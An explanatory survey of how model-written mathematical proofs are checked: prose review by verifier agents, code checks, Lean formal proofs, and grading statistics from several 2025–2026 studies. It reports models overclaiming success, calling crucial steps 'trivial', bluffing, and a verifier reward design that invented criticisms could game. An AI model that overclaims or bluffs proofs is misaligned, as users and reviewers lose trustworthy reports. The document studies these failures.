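# Checking mathematical proofs written by language models: prose review, code and formal proof

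## What each kind of check can establish

A mathematical proof derives a statement from accepted starting points by steps that allow no exceptions. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now write proofs in large numbers. On October 6, 2026, the AI company OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers. The company said its models had worked for an average of three hours on each result, the mathematician Benjamin Friedman reports in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). A sign error has since forced the retraction of three of the papers, according to *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, Xena.

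Checking a proof means looking for errors before anyone relies on the theorem. A person or a model can read the proof. A program can test the claims that can be computed. Or someone can rewrite the proof in a formal language so that a proof assistant, software built for this purpose, can check every inference. Passing each kind of check means something different.

### The steps a written proof leaves out

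A written proof is a proof in ordinary mathematical prose, and it leaves routine steps to the reader. A very old example shows that √2 is not a fraction. Suppose √2 = a/b in lowest terms. Then a² = 2b², so a² is even, so a is even, say a = 2c. Substituting gives b² = 2c², so b is even too, which contradicts the assumption that a/b is in lowest terms.

Most mathematicians would accept this in a few seconds, but the argument moves from "a² is even" to "a is even" without giving a reason. That implication is a proof obligation, a statement that someone must establish for a step of the proof to hold. It does hold here, because the square of an odd number is odd. The same argument fails with 4 in place of 2. Suppose √4 = a/b in lowest terms. Then a² = 4b², so 4 divides a², so 4 divides a, say a = 4c. Then b² = 4c², so 4 divides b as well, and √4 is not a fraction. But √4 is 2. The error is inferring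 that 4 divides a number because it divides the number's square, since 4 divides 2² but does not divide 2. The two proofs read almost identically, but the unstated obligation is true in the first and false in the second.

Mathematicians could in principle write proofs that leave nothing out. About a century ago David Hilbert defined a proof as a sequence of formal statements, each of which is either an axiom of logic or a statement B that follows from two earlier statements, A and "A implies B". Nesterov (2026) quotes this definition in *Can AI truly prove anything?* and knows of no mathematician who has ever tried to submit an article that strictly follows it. Full detail would hide the idea of the proof among thousands of trivial lines. Friedman, drawing on the philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes, describes deduction as a dialogue between a prover and a sceptic who resists belief until compelled.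 Someone writing a proof anticipates and answers the objections a competent sceptic would raise, and can leave out the other details.

This convention works partly because readers trust authors. When a professional writes "clearly", the reader assumes that the author could supply the argument on request. A language model learns to write "clearly" from the same literature, but it may not be able to supply the argument.

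### A right answer and a right proof

For years, developers measured models' mathematical ability mostly by answer grading, in which a program compares the final number or formula with a known answer. This takes little effort and works for contests such as the AIME, an American high-school competition whose answers are whole numbers. Proof grading judges the whole argument, and for most of that period it needed expert human readers.

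*Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven leading models on the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), all of which require proofs. Each model attempted each problem four times. Four judges with experience at the level of a national olympiad team marked the solutions out of seven points, with two judges on every problem. Leading models of that time matched top human contestants on competitions graded on final answers, but the best of the eleven averaged only 12.6 points out of 42 on these proofs, or 30%, and most scored below 5%.

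The judges also recorded the first error in each solution, which was most often flawed logic. Models labelled crucial steps "trivial" and often asserted that a pattern held in all cases after checking only a few small ones. Human contestants usually know when they have failed to solve a problem, but the models claimed success in nearly all their write-ups.

One of the six problems asks for all positive integers k such that a certain sum of k-th powers, divided by n + 1, is a whole number for every n. The answer is all even k. A solver could guess this from a small table of values and get full marks under answer grading without proving anything. Answer grading can also err in the other direction. A model called QwQ correctly deduced that every even number works but entered only 2 as its final answer.

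Later work measured the gap between correct answers and correct proofs, and found that it depends heavily on the model, the type of problem and the strictness of the marking. Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025), in *The Open Proof Corpus*, had human judges grade over 5,000 model-written proofs. On problems with a known final answer, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 8% of its accuracy when the proof also had to be right, while OpenAI's o3 lost almost 30%. The drop was much larger for inequalities in *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (2025), where Grok 3 mini's accuracy fell from 71.5% to 6.0% once the scoring covered every step.

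These models are now old. By May 2026, GPT-5.5 had reached 98% on that year's USAMO (*Beyond Benchmarks*, 2026), and in July a model from the Chinese company RedNote earned a perfect 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) (Chen, 2026, *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*). The gap between answers and reasoning is also smaller for the best and largest models (*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, 2026). But better models do not make answer grading more informative about a particular proof. A new theorem also usually has no answer to compare, because the statement is already given and the only question is whether the argument for it holds.

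### What a pass means

In prose review, a person or a language model reads a written proof and judges whether it is correct. A model that does this is called a verifier agent, and it often has tools and works over several rounds. Acceptance establishes that this reader, with this much skill and attention, found no error. That can be strong evidence, but acceptance also depends on the standard the reader applies. Petrov and colleagues followed olympiad custom and gave partial credit for meaningful progress, whereas the graders in *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026), which covers the 2026 IMO, awarded 7 only for a complete argument and 0 if any step the argument depended on lacked a proof. Contest graders may also have a reference solution, a known correct proof for comparison, which does not exist for a new theorem.

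A code check is a program run to test a claim made in a proof, for example by computing cases or comparing two formulas. It is very good at refuting claims, because one counterexample is enough. A loop over small numbers finds the flaw in the √4 argument almost at once, at a = 2. Finding no counterexample is weaker evidence that a claim is true. The formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime number for every n from 0 to 39, so a program that stopped there would report no failures, but at n = 40 the value is 1681, which is 41². A computation proves a claim only if it covers every case the claim includes. This is possible for some finite claims, but enumeration alone cannot cover every case of a statement about all whole numbers.

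A formal proof is written in a formal language, in enough detail that a program can check every inference. The idea of machine checking goes back to Automath, a language that the Dutch mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn began to design in 1967 for expressing whole mathematical theories in checkable form. In the 1970s, L. S. van Benthem Jutting translated an entire textbook, Edmund Landau's *Foundations of Analysis*, into Automath and checked the result. Acceptance means that every inference follows from the stated axioms and definitions. Routine steps must also be justified. In the √2 proof, for example, the author would have to prove or cite the fact that a number with an even square is even.

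Most AI-written formal mathematics today uses Lean, a language for formal proofs and a program that checks them, which Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013 while at Microsoft. Its main library of definitions and theorems is Mathlib, which human experts review and new proofs can cite. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, puts Mathlib at nearly 300,000 theorems, over 100,000 definitions and 2.5 million lines of code. A small part of Lean called the kernel decides whether to accept a finished proof by checking each inference. People, search programs and language models can produce the proof by any method, and none of them needs to be trustworthy because the kernel repeats the check. This relies on the kernel being trustworthy, and in 2026 it had a bug that could let false proofs through.

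The kernel checks only the formal statement's proof, so somebody still has to confirm the statement match, which means that the formal statement has the same meaning as the written theorem. Buzzard gives a two-line example in which Lean code appears to state Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ is different from cⁿ. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, so a = b = c = 0 makes the claim false. This mistake is fairly harmless, since nobody can prove a false statement in a sound system. A mistake that makes the statement too easy to prove is worse. If the formal version contains an assumption that no number satisfies, the kernel will correctly accept a trivial proof that gives no support to the written theorem.

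### Two kinds of mistake

A false acceptance passes a wrong proof. A false rejection fails a correct one. (Papers on the subject often write "false positive", but some use it for the first mistake and some for the second.)

Whether false acceptance or false rejection matters more depends on what the user does next. For a mathematician who plans to build on a theorem, false acceptance is worse, because every later result inherits the error and nobody may look at the original proof again for years. Someone searching through thousands of candidate proofs may worry more about false rejection. If only one candidate is right and the checker rejects it, the search fails, whereas a stricter check at the end can still catch a wrong candidate that was accepted.

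False acceptances also make up a larger share of accepted proofs when correct proofs are rare. Suppose a checker rejects 5% of correct proofs and accepts 5% of wrong ones, roughly the error rate Dekoninck and colleagues estimate for their expert judges. If 100 of 1,000 proofs are correct, it accepts 95 of the correct ones and 45 of the 900 wrong ones, so nearly a third of the proofs it accepts are wrong. If 500 were correct, it would accept 475 correct proofs and 25 wrong ones, so only 5% would be wrong. An error rate alone therefore doesn't show how reliable an accepted proof is, and it can be badly misleading on hard problems, where most attempts fail.

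Lean has the opposite imbalance. It very rarely accepts an invalid proof of the formal statement, but a failure to compile is poor evidence that the mathematics is wrong. Petrov and colleagues point out that a minor error can make an otherwise valid formal proof fail. Friedman's essay includes a screenshot of an unfinished Lean proof about √2 in which Lean has marked an error at the step where the numerator and denominator share no common factor. That fact is true, but the line of code meant to justify it failed.

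### Why people and models still read proofs

Formal checks give much more assurance than reading, but they have not replaced it, partly because Lean's library, Mathlib, lacks the definitions that much of modern research needs. A theorem can be stated in Lean only after someone has defined every object it mentions. Xena describes an attempt to write down the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry. The statement alone needed over 10,000 lines of code on top of Mathlib. Mathlib also lacks most of the sporadic simple groups, which any statement of the classification of finite simple groups must list. People have to check new definitions too, so gaps in the library bring back some of the reading that formal proof was supposed to save.

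Another reason is the labour of translation. Asterisk's *automating math* notes that a formal proof is much longer than a paper one and takes longer to write. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest packing of spheres, took about 20 work-years, by Hales's count. This reason is weakening quickly. Autoformalisation, in which an AI system translates written mathematics into a formal language, became practical during 2026. That September, Anthropic announced that its models had produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Ordinary researchers have benefited too. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) describes formalising two joint papers in Lean within a month in early 2026, after about ten hours of classes on the language.

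Still, translation can take a lot of computing power and money. The Fermat proof runs to 13 million lines. Buzzard's own computer ran out of memory trying to compile it, but it compiled on a borrowed machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. *Beyond Benchmarks* cites costs of over $50 per problem for some recent systems. Even OpenAI, which has plenty of computing power, supplied Lean code for only around 45% of its 722 papers, and for none of the three that were retracted.

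A reader can also judge half-finished ideas, which a formal checker cannot. "Try induction on the dimension" may be a good suggestion or a hopeless one, but it contains nothing yet for a kernel to check. In the system that *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes, models write candidate proofs in prose, other passes criticise them, and the system revises and tries again, without a formal prover at any stage. It scored 30 out of 42 at the 2026 IMO, enough to reach the gold-medal threshold. Even systems that produce Lean proofs often start from prose. *Goedel-Architect* (2026) formally solved three of the six USAMO 2026 problems, each time using a prose proof from another model as a structural guide.

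This division of labour is not fixed. Taylor uses Lean during research to establish "checkpoints" in long papers whose five or six parts must all fit together at the end. The checkpoints let the authors take bigger risks with what remains. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis that he had developed in Lean with the company's Claude model over about six weeks. It came with only a four-page document, which included a sketch of the argument.

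Friedman wants human readers for a different reason, which faster translation does not remove. He believes theorems that Lean has verified, but calls this "basically an appeal to authority" and holds that he does not know a result is true until he has studied the proof and convinced himself. One can accept this claim about what a person knows without doubting Lean's kernel.

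## How a verifier agent reads a written proof

The simplest way to check a proof with a language model is to paste in the theorem and the proof and ask for a verdict. *Evaluating Frontier LLMs on PhD-Level Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had to answer 1 if the proof was correct, complete and rigorous and 0 otherwise, with no explanation. A prompt like this takes little enough compute to run over a whole benchmark. But without an explanation, the author of a rejected proof doesn't know what to repair, and the reader of an accepted one can't tell whether the model worked through the hard step or skimmed it.

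In *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, Sun (2026) blames many mistakes of whole-proof judges on "context poisoning", in which plausible text around a bad step makes the step look sound. Sun instead uses an agent that splits the proof into steps and tries to write out the missing detail of each one. If it can't, it treats the step as suspect. The agent runs on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and works in ordinary prose, without a proof assistant.

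### Fixing the theorem and splitting the proof

A verifier first needs the exact theorem, including the meaning of every term, because a sound argument can prove a different statement. *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* (Feng, Jung and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from February 2026, when Google DeepMind's research agent Aletheia answered a topology question about the "slice filtration". One version of the agent used an archaic meaning of the term, so reviewers classed its answer as a misinterpretation and did not check the mathematics any further. In a later system, described in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026), a model compares the theorem stated in the proof with the assigned problem in a separate stage before any checking begins.

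The agent then splits the proof into steps. In Sun's system, each step contains at most one new claim, and every sentence with mathematical content must appear word for word in some step. This keeps the agent from omitting an awkward sentence or improving it by paraphrasing. If the agent later finds several claims in a step, it can split the step again.

Sun instructs the agent to work on the most critical open step first, which is a sensible order for AI-written proofs. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) collected expert referee reports on 39 such proofs. The referees repeatedly complained that the proofs treated routine parts in meticulous detail but glossed over the most difficult steps, sometimes with an appeal to "standard arguments".

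### Listing what each step uses

For each step, the agent writes down every statement that the step relies on and sorts these statements by where they come from. Sun distinguishes three sources:

- **Local context** is whatever the proof itself supplies, such as definitions, assumptions and earlier results.
- **Global knowledge** is any non-trivial theorem from outside the proof.
- **Background theory** is routine material, such as elementary logic and arithmetic, that no reader would ask the author to justify.

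Sun illustrates this with the proof that √2 is not a fraction. Take the step from "a² is even" to "a is even". The local context is that a is a whole number and a² is even. The global knowledge is that, for every whole number n, if n² is even, then n is even. The step otherwise needs only elementary logic. A later step substitutes a = 2k into 2b² = a² and gets 2b² = 4k². The two starting equations come from the local context, the arithmetic is background, and the step uses no outside theorem.

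Doing the same exercise on the false proof about √4 would put the bad divisibility rule in a sentence of its own, where it is much harder to overlook.

A verifier also needs to track which assumptions hold at each step. If a proof treats even and odd n separately, the odd case cannot use anything that depends on n being even. A proof can also quote its own earlier result in a stronger form than it proved. Barkallah and colleagues give an example in which a model attempting a 2024 olympiad problem showed that a certain set S could not contain both a number d and its negative −d. A later lemma used this as if all the nonzero elements of S had the same sign, but the set {1, −2} satisfies the first condition and not the second.

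Theorems cited from other work cause the most trouble. Sun's agent keeps a ledger of them, and each entry records the theorem exactly as the proof uses it, a proof or precise source, and an explanation of why its conditions hold in this proof. Checking that the cited paper exists is not enough, because the paper may not contain the theorem. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports that training Aletheia to search the web greatly reduced its citations of invented papers, but subtler errors remained. In one case, Aletheia credited a "classical result" to a real 1976 paper that does not contain it.

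### Writing out the detail and recording a verdict

Once the step's sources are listed, the agent tries to derive the step's claim from them in full. The derivation must reach the same claim by the same argument as the original step. Otherwise, a capable model could prove the claim another way and pass a broken argument because its conclusion happens to be true.

Every step starts as open. It becomes verified once the written derivation reaches the claim and every outside theorem in it has support. To mark a step as flawed, the agent must produce an explicit flaw witness, which can be a specific false statement, an inference that does not follow from the written premises, a contradiction with something the agent has already verified, or an outside theorem whose conditions fail. A complaint that the step "needs more justification" doesn't qualify. Neither does the agent's failure to prove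 something hard, which leaves the step open.

The agent then uses a separate prompt to confirm each suspected flaw. It rereads the passage, consults sources and decides whether the objection applies to the claim as the proof uses it. Imprecise wording counts as a flaw only if it changes the mathematics. In one run on a topology proof, the agent marked a formula about signatures, which are invariants of manifolds, as flawed because a published theorem seemed to contradict it. On rereading, it found that the theorem concerned a different construction of the signature from the one in the proof, so it withdrew the objection and reopened the step.

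The same run shows how hard the "same route" rule is to apply. The proof asserted a link between the signature and another invariant without proving it. The agent verified the link with its own argument, starting from a known formula over the complex numbers. That argument could count as supplying detail or as supplying a missing proof, and Sun's rules leave the model to decide which.

The agent accepts a proof only when it has verified every step. It rejects the proof as soon as it confirms one flaw, or after five consecutive attempts in which it neither verifies nor splits an open step. A rejection can therefore mean that the agent found an error or merely that it got stuck. An author should check the record to see which, because a step where the agent got stuck may need only a reference.

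No program enforces any of this. One model writes the derivation, sorts the sources and decides whether they suffice, and Sun does not check that the model follows the scheme correctly. Sun claims only that trying to write everything out exposes errors, even if the model follows the scheme imperfectly.

### A test on 21 research proofs

Testing such an agent requires research-level proofs that experts have already judged. Sun took them from First Proof, a project that began as a test of whether AI systems could solve research problems. In February 2026 eleven mathematicians posted ten questions from their own research, as Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues explain in *First Proof* (2026). The mathematicians had solved all ten, with proofs of about five pages or less, but kept the answers encrypted for about a week so that no system could look them up. A correct proof could differ from theirs,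 so human experts had to grade the attempts. OpenAI's internal model correctly solved about five of the ten, and a majority of assessors accepted six of Aletheia's solutions, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026).

Sun selected 11 valid proofs, nine by Aletheia and two by OpenAI's model, and 10 invalid ones. Eight of the invalid proofs came from models that the First Proof mathematicians had tried themselves and criticised in their commentary. The other two were by Aletheia and OpenAI. Each checking method ran three times on every proof, and the table gives averages. Rejecting a proof counted as a success only if the method also identified a faulty step.

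| Method | Valid proofs accepted (of 11) | Invalid proofs rejected (of 10) | Total correct (of 21) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, one prompt for the whole proof | 8.33 | 7.67 | 16 |
| Codex with GPT-5.4, whole proof, told to be strict | 7.33 | 8 | 15.33 |
| Codex with GPT-5.4, one sentence at a time | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| Sun's step-level agent | 8 | 10 | 18 |

Sun's agent was the only method with no false acceptances. The other three all accepted proof 7A, Aletheia's first answer to Question 7. The error is in the proof's use of an outside theorem. The proof relies on the Euler characteristic, a whole number that generalises the count of vertices minus edges plus faces, doubling when one space covers another twice over. This is true for finite complexes, but the proof asserts it for infinite ones as well. The rest of the step follows correctly from the false rule, which makes the passage convincing.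 An agent that has to state the rule separately and find support for it is at least checking the part that contains the error.

Sun's agent did no better overall than sentence-by-sentence reading, which used almost the same prompts but kept no ledger and did not sort its sources. Both reached a total of 18, though sentence-by-sentence reading made one more false acceptance and one fewer false rejection. Most of the gain over whole-proof judging may therefore come from reading slowly, and the bookkeeping may account for only one proof.

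Ten invalid proofs are also too few to establish a low error rate. An agent that wrongly accepted one flawed proof in five would reject all ten about 11% of the time. Repeating the runs doesn't help much, since the proofs stay the same. Sun also chose the eight proofs from the First Proof commentary because their errors were unambiguous, and borderline cases would presumably be harder. Sun later cut proof 7A down to its main argument, added an assumption that had been distracting the agent, and ran the check ten more times. The agent rejected the proof nine times and accepted it once, having marked the bad step as verified on its first pass without examining it carefully. In some of the nine rejections, the agent gave a poor reason. It objected that the step contradicted earlier statements, but the step belonged to a proof by contradiction, where that is supposed to happen.

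Some of the labels are also uncertain. Sun counts Aletheia's proof 8B as valid, and the agent accepted it, but of the seven experts Feng and colleagues consulted, five called it correct and two considered it incomplete. Three experts had accepted another answer to the same question, 8A, after a quick look, but the verdict changed to "inadequate" on closer reading.

The models may also have seen the answers, which had been public since February 13. Sun discarded any run with a mention of First Proof material in its log. But Gemini 3.1 Pro, given a single prompt to "find any flaws or nontrivial gaps", classified all 21 proofs correctly, better than any method in the table. Sun suspects leakage. The wording of the prompt or the choice of model may also matter more than the elaborate procedure, and this experiment cannot separate those explanations. It does show that writing out the steps can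 catch a research-level error that the same model misses when it reads the proof whole.

### Rejecting a correct proof over a convention

Sun's agent rejected three valid proofs: Aletheia's 7B, 10A and 10B. Proof 7B was a second answer to Question 7, quite different from the first.

Question 7 is whether a certain kind of uniform lattice can be the fundamental group of a compact manifold without boundary whose universal cover has the same rational homology as a point. A uniform lattice is a discrete subgroup of a continuous group such that every element of the larger group lies within a bounded distance of the subgroup. Here the continuous group is real semi-simple, and the lattice contains an element of order 2, meaning a non-identity element that gives the identity when applied twice.

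Proof 7B is an argument by contradiction that the manifold does not exist. It assumes that the manifold exists and uses it to build a map between two closed manifolds. The map has a degree D, an integer that measures how many times it wraps one manifold around the other. One argument shows that D is even and another shows that D is 1 or −1, which is a contradiction.

Setting up this map requires a large subgroup of the lattice in which only the identity has finite order. The proof uses Selberg's lemma to obtain one, but the lemma applies to finitely generated linear groups. A group is linear if its elements can be represented faithfully by matrices. The proof refers to the lattice as "the finitely generated linear group Γ" without showing that it is linear. Linearity is not among the question's assumptions, and under the general definition a subgroup of a semisimple Lie group need not be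 linear.

Specialists in this area assume linearity without stating it. Sun's agent did not recognize this convention and did not add the assumption to its local context. That left a condition of Selberg's lemma unsupported, and the proof failed in all three runs.

All three experts whom Feng and colleagues asked had judged 7B correct, so this counts as a false rejection, although the objection is accurate about the text as written. A human referee from a neighbouring field might also raise it, and the author would settle it in one line. The rejections on Question 10 were similar. The question describes a matrix as positive semidefinite, which allows zeros on its diagonal, but the proofs divide by the diagonal entries. Experts assume that in practice those entries are positive.

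An author can reduce such rejections by stating the field's conventions along with the theorem. When Sun supplied the linearity assumption and a sketch of the reference solution, the agent withdrew its objection about signatures and verified 7B from start to finish. Because Sun added both at once, the run doesn't show that the missing convention was the only obstacle. Sun suggests that future agents should ask a human expert about such ambiguities.

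### Verifiers that send a proof back

Unlike Sun's agent, which judges a finished proof, Aletheia's verifier is part of the system that writes the proof. A generator drafts a solution and the verifier reads it. If the verifier approves the draft, it becomes the final output. If the draft needs minor fixes, it goes to a reviser, and if it has worse problems, the generator starts over. This continues until the verifier approves a draft or the attempts run out.

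All three parts use Gemini models, but Feng and colleagues separated them because they saw a model recognise flaws it had overlooked while generating the solution, once it no longer had access to its intermediate reasoning. They suggest this may happen because training rewards models for guessing or bluffing, or because a long chain of reasoning gives misleading support to whatever conclusion it reached.

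The verifier also lets the system decline to answer. On an internal set of PhD-level exercises, Aletheia returned solutions to fewer than 60% of the problems, and more than 82% of those solutions were correct. Feng and colleagues think the gain in accuracy is worth the unanswered problems, because experts have little time to check solutions. Google DeepMind (2026) also describes the ability to admit failure as a key feature for researchers who work with the agent.

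Two versions of Aletheia each answered the same six First Proof questions. These twelve answers had also gone through a final review prompt, which sorts solutions into correct, wrong and fixable and rewrites the fixable ones. Experts judged nine of the twelve correct, counting the disputed 8B. The other three were the answer that misread "slice filtration", the inadequate 8A and the flawed 7A. The review prompt had classed 7A as fixable and rewritten it, but the final version still contained the false rule about Euler characteristics.

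Retrying also affects how strongly an approval suggests that a proof is correct. If a generator keeps revising until the verifier approves, the final proof may be correct, or it may contain a kind of error that this verifier misses. More rounds give both outcomes more chances to occur. But needing many rounds doesn't by itself mean a proof is wrong. The experts found proof 7B correct, although it took about ten times as much computation as anything Aletheia had attempted before, partly because it needed more exchanges to pass the verifier.

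### Training a verifier and checking its criticisms

Sun and the Aletheia team steer their verifiers largely through prompts. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained one for the purpose. They collected 17,503 contest problems, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample of these. A complete and rigorous proof scored 1, a sound proof with minor errors or omissions scored 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one scored 0. The verifier had to list the problems it found in a proof and then predict the experts' score. In reinforcement learning, its reward for a properly formatted answer was

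reward = 1 − |predicted score − expert score|.

This formula rewards a correct score even when the explanation is wrong. If a proof deserves 0 because it divides by zero, a verifier that predicts 0 but cites a nonexistent error still earns the full reward. A verifier trained this way would learn to give accurate scores with unreliable explanations, which are of little use to anyone trying to repair the proof.

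Shao and colleagues closed the loophole with a second model that checks the criticisms. Mathematicians graded a set of the verifier's reports on whether the reported problems existed and justified the score, and the second model learned to predict those grades. The researchers then multiplied the verifier's reward by the second model's grade, so an invented criticism could reduce the reward to zero. The average grade that the second model gave the reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the verifier's scores stayed the same. Grades from mathematicians on new reports would be stronger evidence of improvement, because training had rewarded the verifier for getting high grades from the second model.

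This design relies on the observation that confirming a reported error is easier than finding one. Shao and colleagues used the same idea to produce more training data. The verifier reads a new proof many times, and the second model checks each report of a problem. If the second model confirms enough of the reports that give the lowest score, the proof gets that score. If it confirms none of the reported problems, the proof gets a 1. Unclear cases go to experts or are discarded. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human labelling entirely.

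Sun's confirmation stage does a similar job without extra training. Both designs guard mainly against false rejections caused by imaginary errors. Neither gives the same scrutiny to steps the verifier has approved. Sun lists this as a limitation and proposes an adversarial second pass over verified steps.

The two systems also differ on citations. The DeepSeekMath-V2 rubric gives no credit for a reference unless the solution also proves the cited result, while Sun's agent accepts a precise source. The DeepSeekMath-V2 rule suits olympiad problems, which rely on school mathematics, but it would fail almost any research paper.

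### Reading the same proof several times

The remaining way to catch a missed error is to reread the proof from scratch. On its hardest problems, DeepSeekMath-V2 refines a pool of candidate proofs for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if one passes all 64 independent readings. Barkallah and colleagues likewise reject a proof if any reading finds an error, a rule they take from *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025). Each additional reading can only add objections, so this rule makes false acceptance less likely and false rejection more likely.

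Barkallah and colleagues also have the verifier read the proof in short parts, because models tend to perform worse as their input grows. A model first rewrites the proof as a set of self-contained modules, each with its premises, its conclusion and an argument in ordinary language. No module may depend on itself through a chain of others, which rules out circular reasoning. The verifier then checks each module separately, assuming that the results it cites from other modules are correct. Finally, a model separates serious errors from typos, using a level of strictness that the user sets.

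A model may silently fix a gap in the proof or introduce a new one while rewriting it, so an optional repair loop compares the modules with the original text and corrects discrepancies.

These experiments also help answer whether structure adds anything to slow reading, which Sun's 21 proofs left open. On 200 model-written competition proofs, Barkallah and colleagues compared their method with versions that graded each original step separately, with or without the whole solution in view. The full method gave a better trade-off between errors found and false alarms than either version. The test was larger than Sun's but used easier mathematics and a smaller model, GPT-5.4 mini.

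The test on research mathematics used 16 proofs from First Proof's second batch, in which referees had identified 24 errors. Checking each proof once by modules found 66% of the errors, while reading each proof once as a whole found 54%, with about the same share of false alarms. Repeating the modular check raised its figure to 71%, but repeating the whole-proof reading added almost nothing. Repeated readings by one model are evidently not fully independent, since the model often overlooks the same error every time.

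## Measuring how often a verifier is wrong

Researchers measure a verifier's error rates by running it on proofs that experts have already graded, without showing it the grades, and counting the disagreements. Sun's 21 research proofs were too few for this. Olympiad mathematics offers much larger sets of graded proofs because contests share a marking scale from 0 to 7 that many people have experience applying.

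Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025) released IMO-GradingBench in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*. It contains 1,000 model-written solutions to 30 olympiad-level problems, with a human expert's grade for each solution. They balanced the set so that each of four grade bands, from fully correct to worthless, makes up roughly a quarter of it, so the share of correct proofs doesn't reflect how often models succeed.

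### Choosing a pass mark

The experts gave marks, but most users of a verifier want a yes or a no, so the researcher has to choose a pass mark. On the scale that Luong and colleagues use, a 7 means the proof is complete and rigorous, and a 6 means it is almost correct, with minor errors. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026) counts both 6 and 7 as passes. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) counts only 7.

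The studies by Grayzel and by Naik and colleagues both use IMO-GradingBench, but their error rates are not directly comparable because they use different pass marks. If a verifier accepts a proof with one small slip, Grayzel counts the decision as correct, while Naik and colleagues count it as a false acceptance.

### Precision, recall and kappa

Grayzel tested three cheap open-weight models (models anyone can download and run) as judges: GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemma-4-31B. Each judge received the problem, a reference solution and the candidate proof. Under the unanimous rule, a proof passes only if all three judges pass it. The results on the 1,000 proofs were as follows.

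| | Human grade 6 or 7 | Human grade 0 to 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three judges pass it | 265 | 45 | 310 |
| At least one judge fails it | 76 | 614 | 690 |
| Total | 341 | 659 | 1,000 |

*Precision* is the share of accepted proofs that are correct. Here it is 265/310, or 85.5%, so about one acceptance in seven is wrong. *Recall* is the share of correct proofs that the verifier accepts, which is 265/341, or 77.7%. The *false acceptance rate* is the share of wrong proofs that the verifier accepts, which is 45/659, or 6.8%. This rate is lower than one in seven because it divides the same 45 mistakes by the number of wrong proofs instead of the number of accepted proofs.

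The simplest summary is raw agreement, the share of verdicts that match the human ones. Here it is 87.9% (265 + 614 out of 1,000). But a program that rejected every proof would agree with the humans 65.9% of the time. If only 5% of the proofs were correct, that program would reach 95% agreement without accepting any correct proofs.

Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would arise by chance:

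κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

The chance agreement is how often the judges and the humans would agree if the judges still passed 31.0% of proofs and the humans 34.1%, but independently of each other. They would both pass a proof with probability 0.310 × 0.341 ≈ 0.106 and both fail it with probability 0.690 × 0.659 ≈ 0.455, so the chance agreement is about 0.560. This gives κ = (0.879 − 0.560) / (1 − 0.560) ≈ 0.725. Perfect agreement would give 1, and the program that rejects everything gives 0.

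Kappa still counts a false acceptance and a false rejection as equally bad, and it changes with the share of correct proofs in the set. Someone deciding whether to rely on a verifier needs the four counts in the table.

### Majority and unanimous voting

Grayzel initially expected a majority vote of the three judges to be the safest rule. The next table compares that rule with the unanimous rule and with each judge alone. The counts are calculated from the rates Grayzel reports.

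| Judge or rule | False acceptances (of 659) | False rejections (of 341) | Precision | Recall | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 63 | 64 | 81.5% | 81.2% | 0.717 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 120 | 38 | 71.6% | 88.9% | 0.668 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 183 | 16 | 64.0% | 95.3% | 0.604 |
| Majority vote | 107 | 30 | 74.4% | 91.2% | 0.711 |
| Unanimous | 45 | 76 | 85.5% | 77.7% | 0.725 |

Requiring a unanimous vote instead of a majority removes 62 false acceptances and adds 46 false rejections. Overall agreement barely changes, so the choice depends on which mistake is worse. Grayzel noticed the advantage of unanimity partway through the analysis. A finding made that way is suspect, so Grayzel tested it on 600 proofs that had not been used in the exploration. Grayzel had predicted that unanimity would beat the other voting rules outright. It tied with them on agreement, but its precision was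 still higher (86.1% against 77.6% for the majority).

Grayzel also compared the cheap judges with two frontier models on a random sample of 200 proofs. GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the human verdict on 87.5% of them, Claude Opus 4.7 on 85.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 84.0%. In a sample of 200, differences this small could be due to chance. DeepSeek-V4-Flash also performed about as well as the frontier models, but Gemma-4-31B was measurably worse. Grading the whole sample cost 32 cents with GPT-OSS-120B and $32.45 with Claude.

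The same judge can also give different verdicts when it is run again on the same proofs. Over four runs on the same 200 proofs, GPT-OSS-120B's agreement ranged from 82.9% to 87.5%, and the comparison with Claude used the highest of the four figures. The unanimous rule varied less, from 89.5% to 91.5%. Grayzel ran the frontier models only once, so how much their results vary is unknown.

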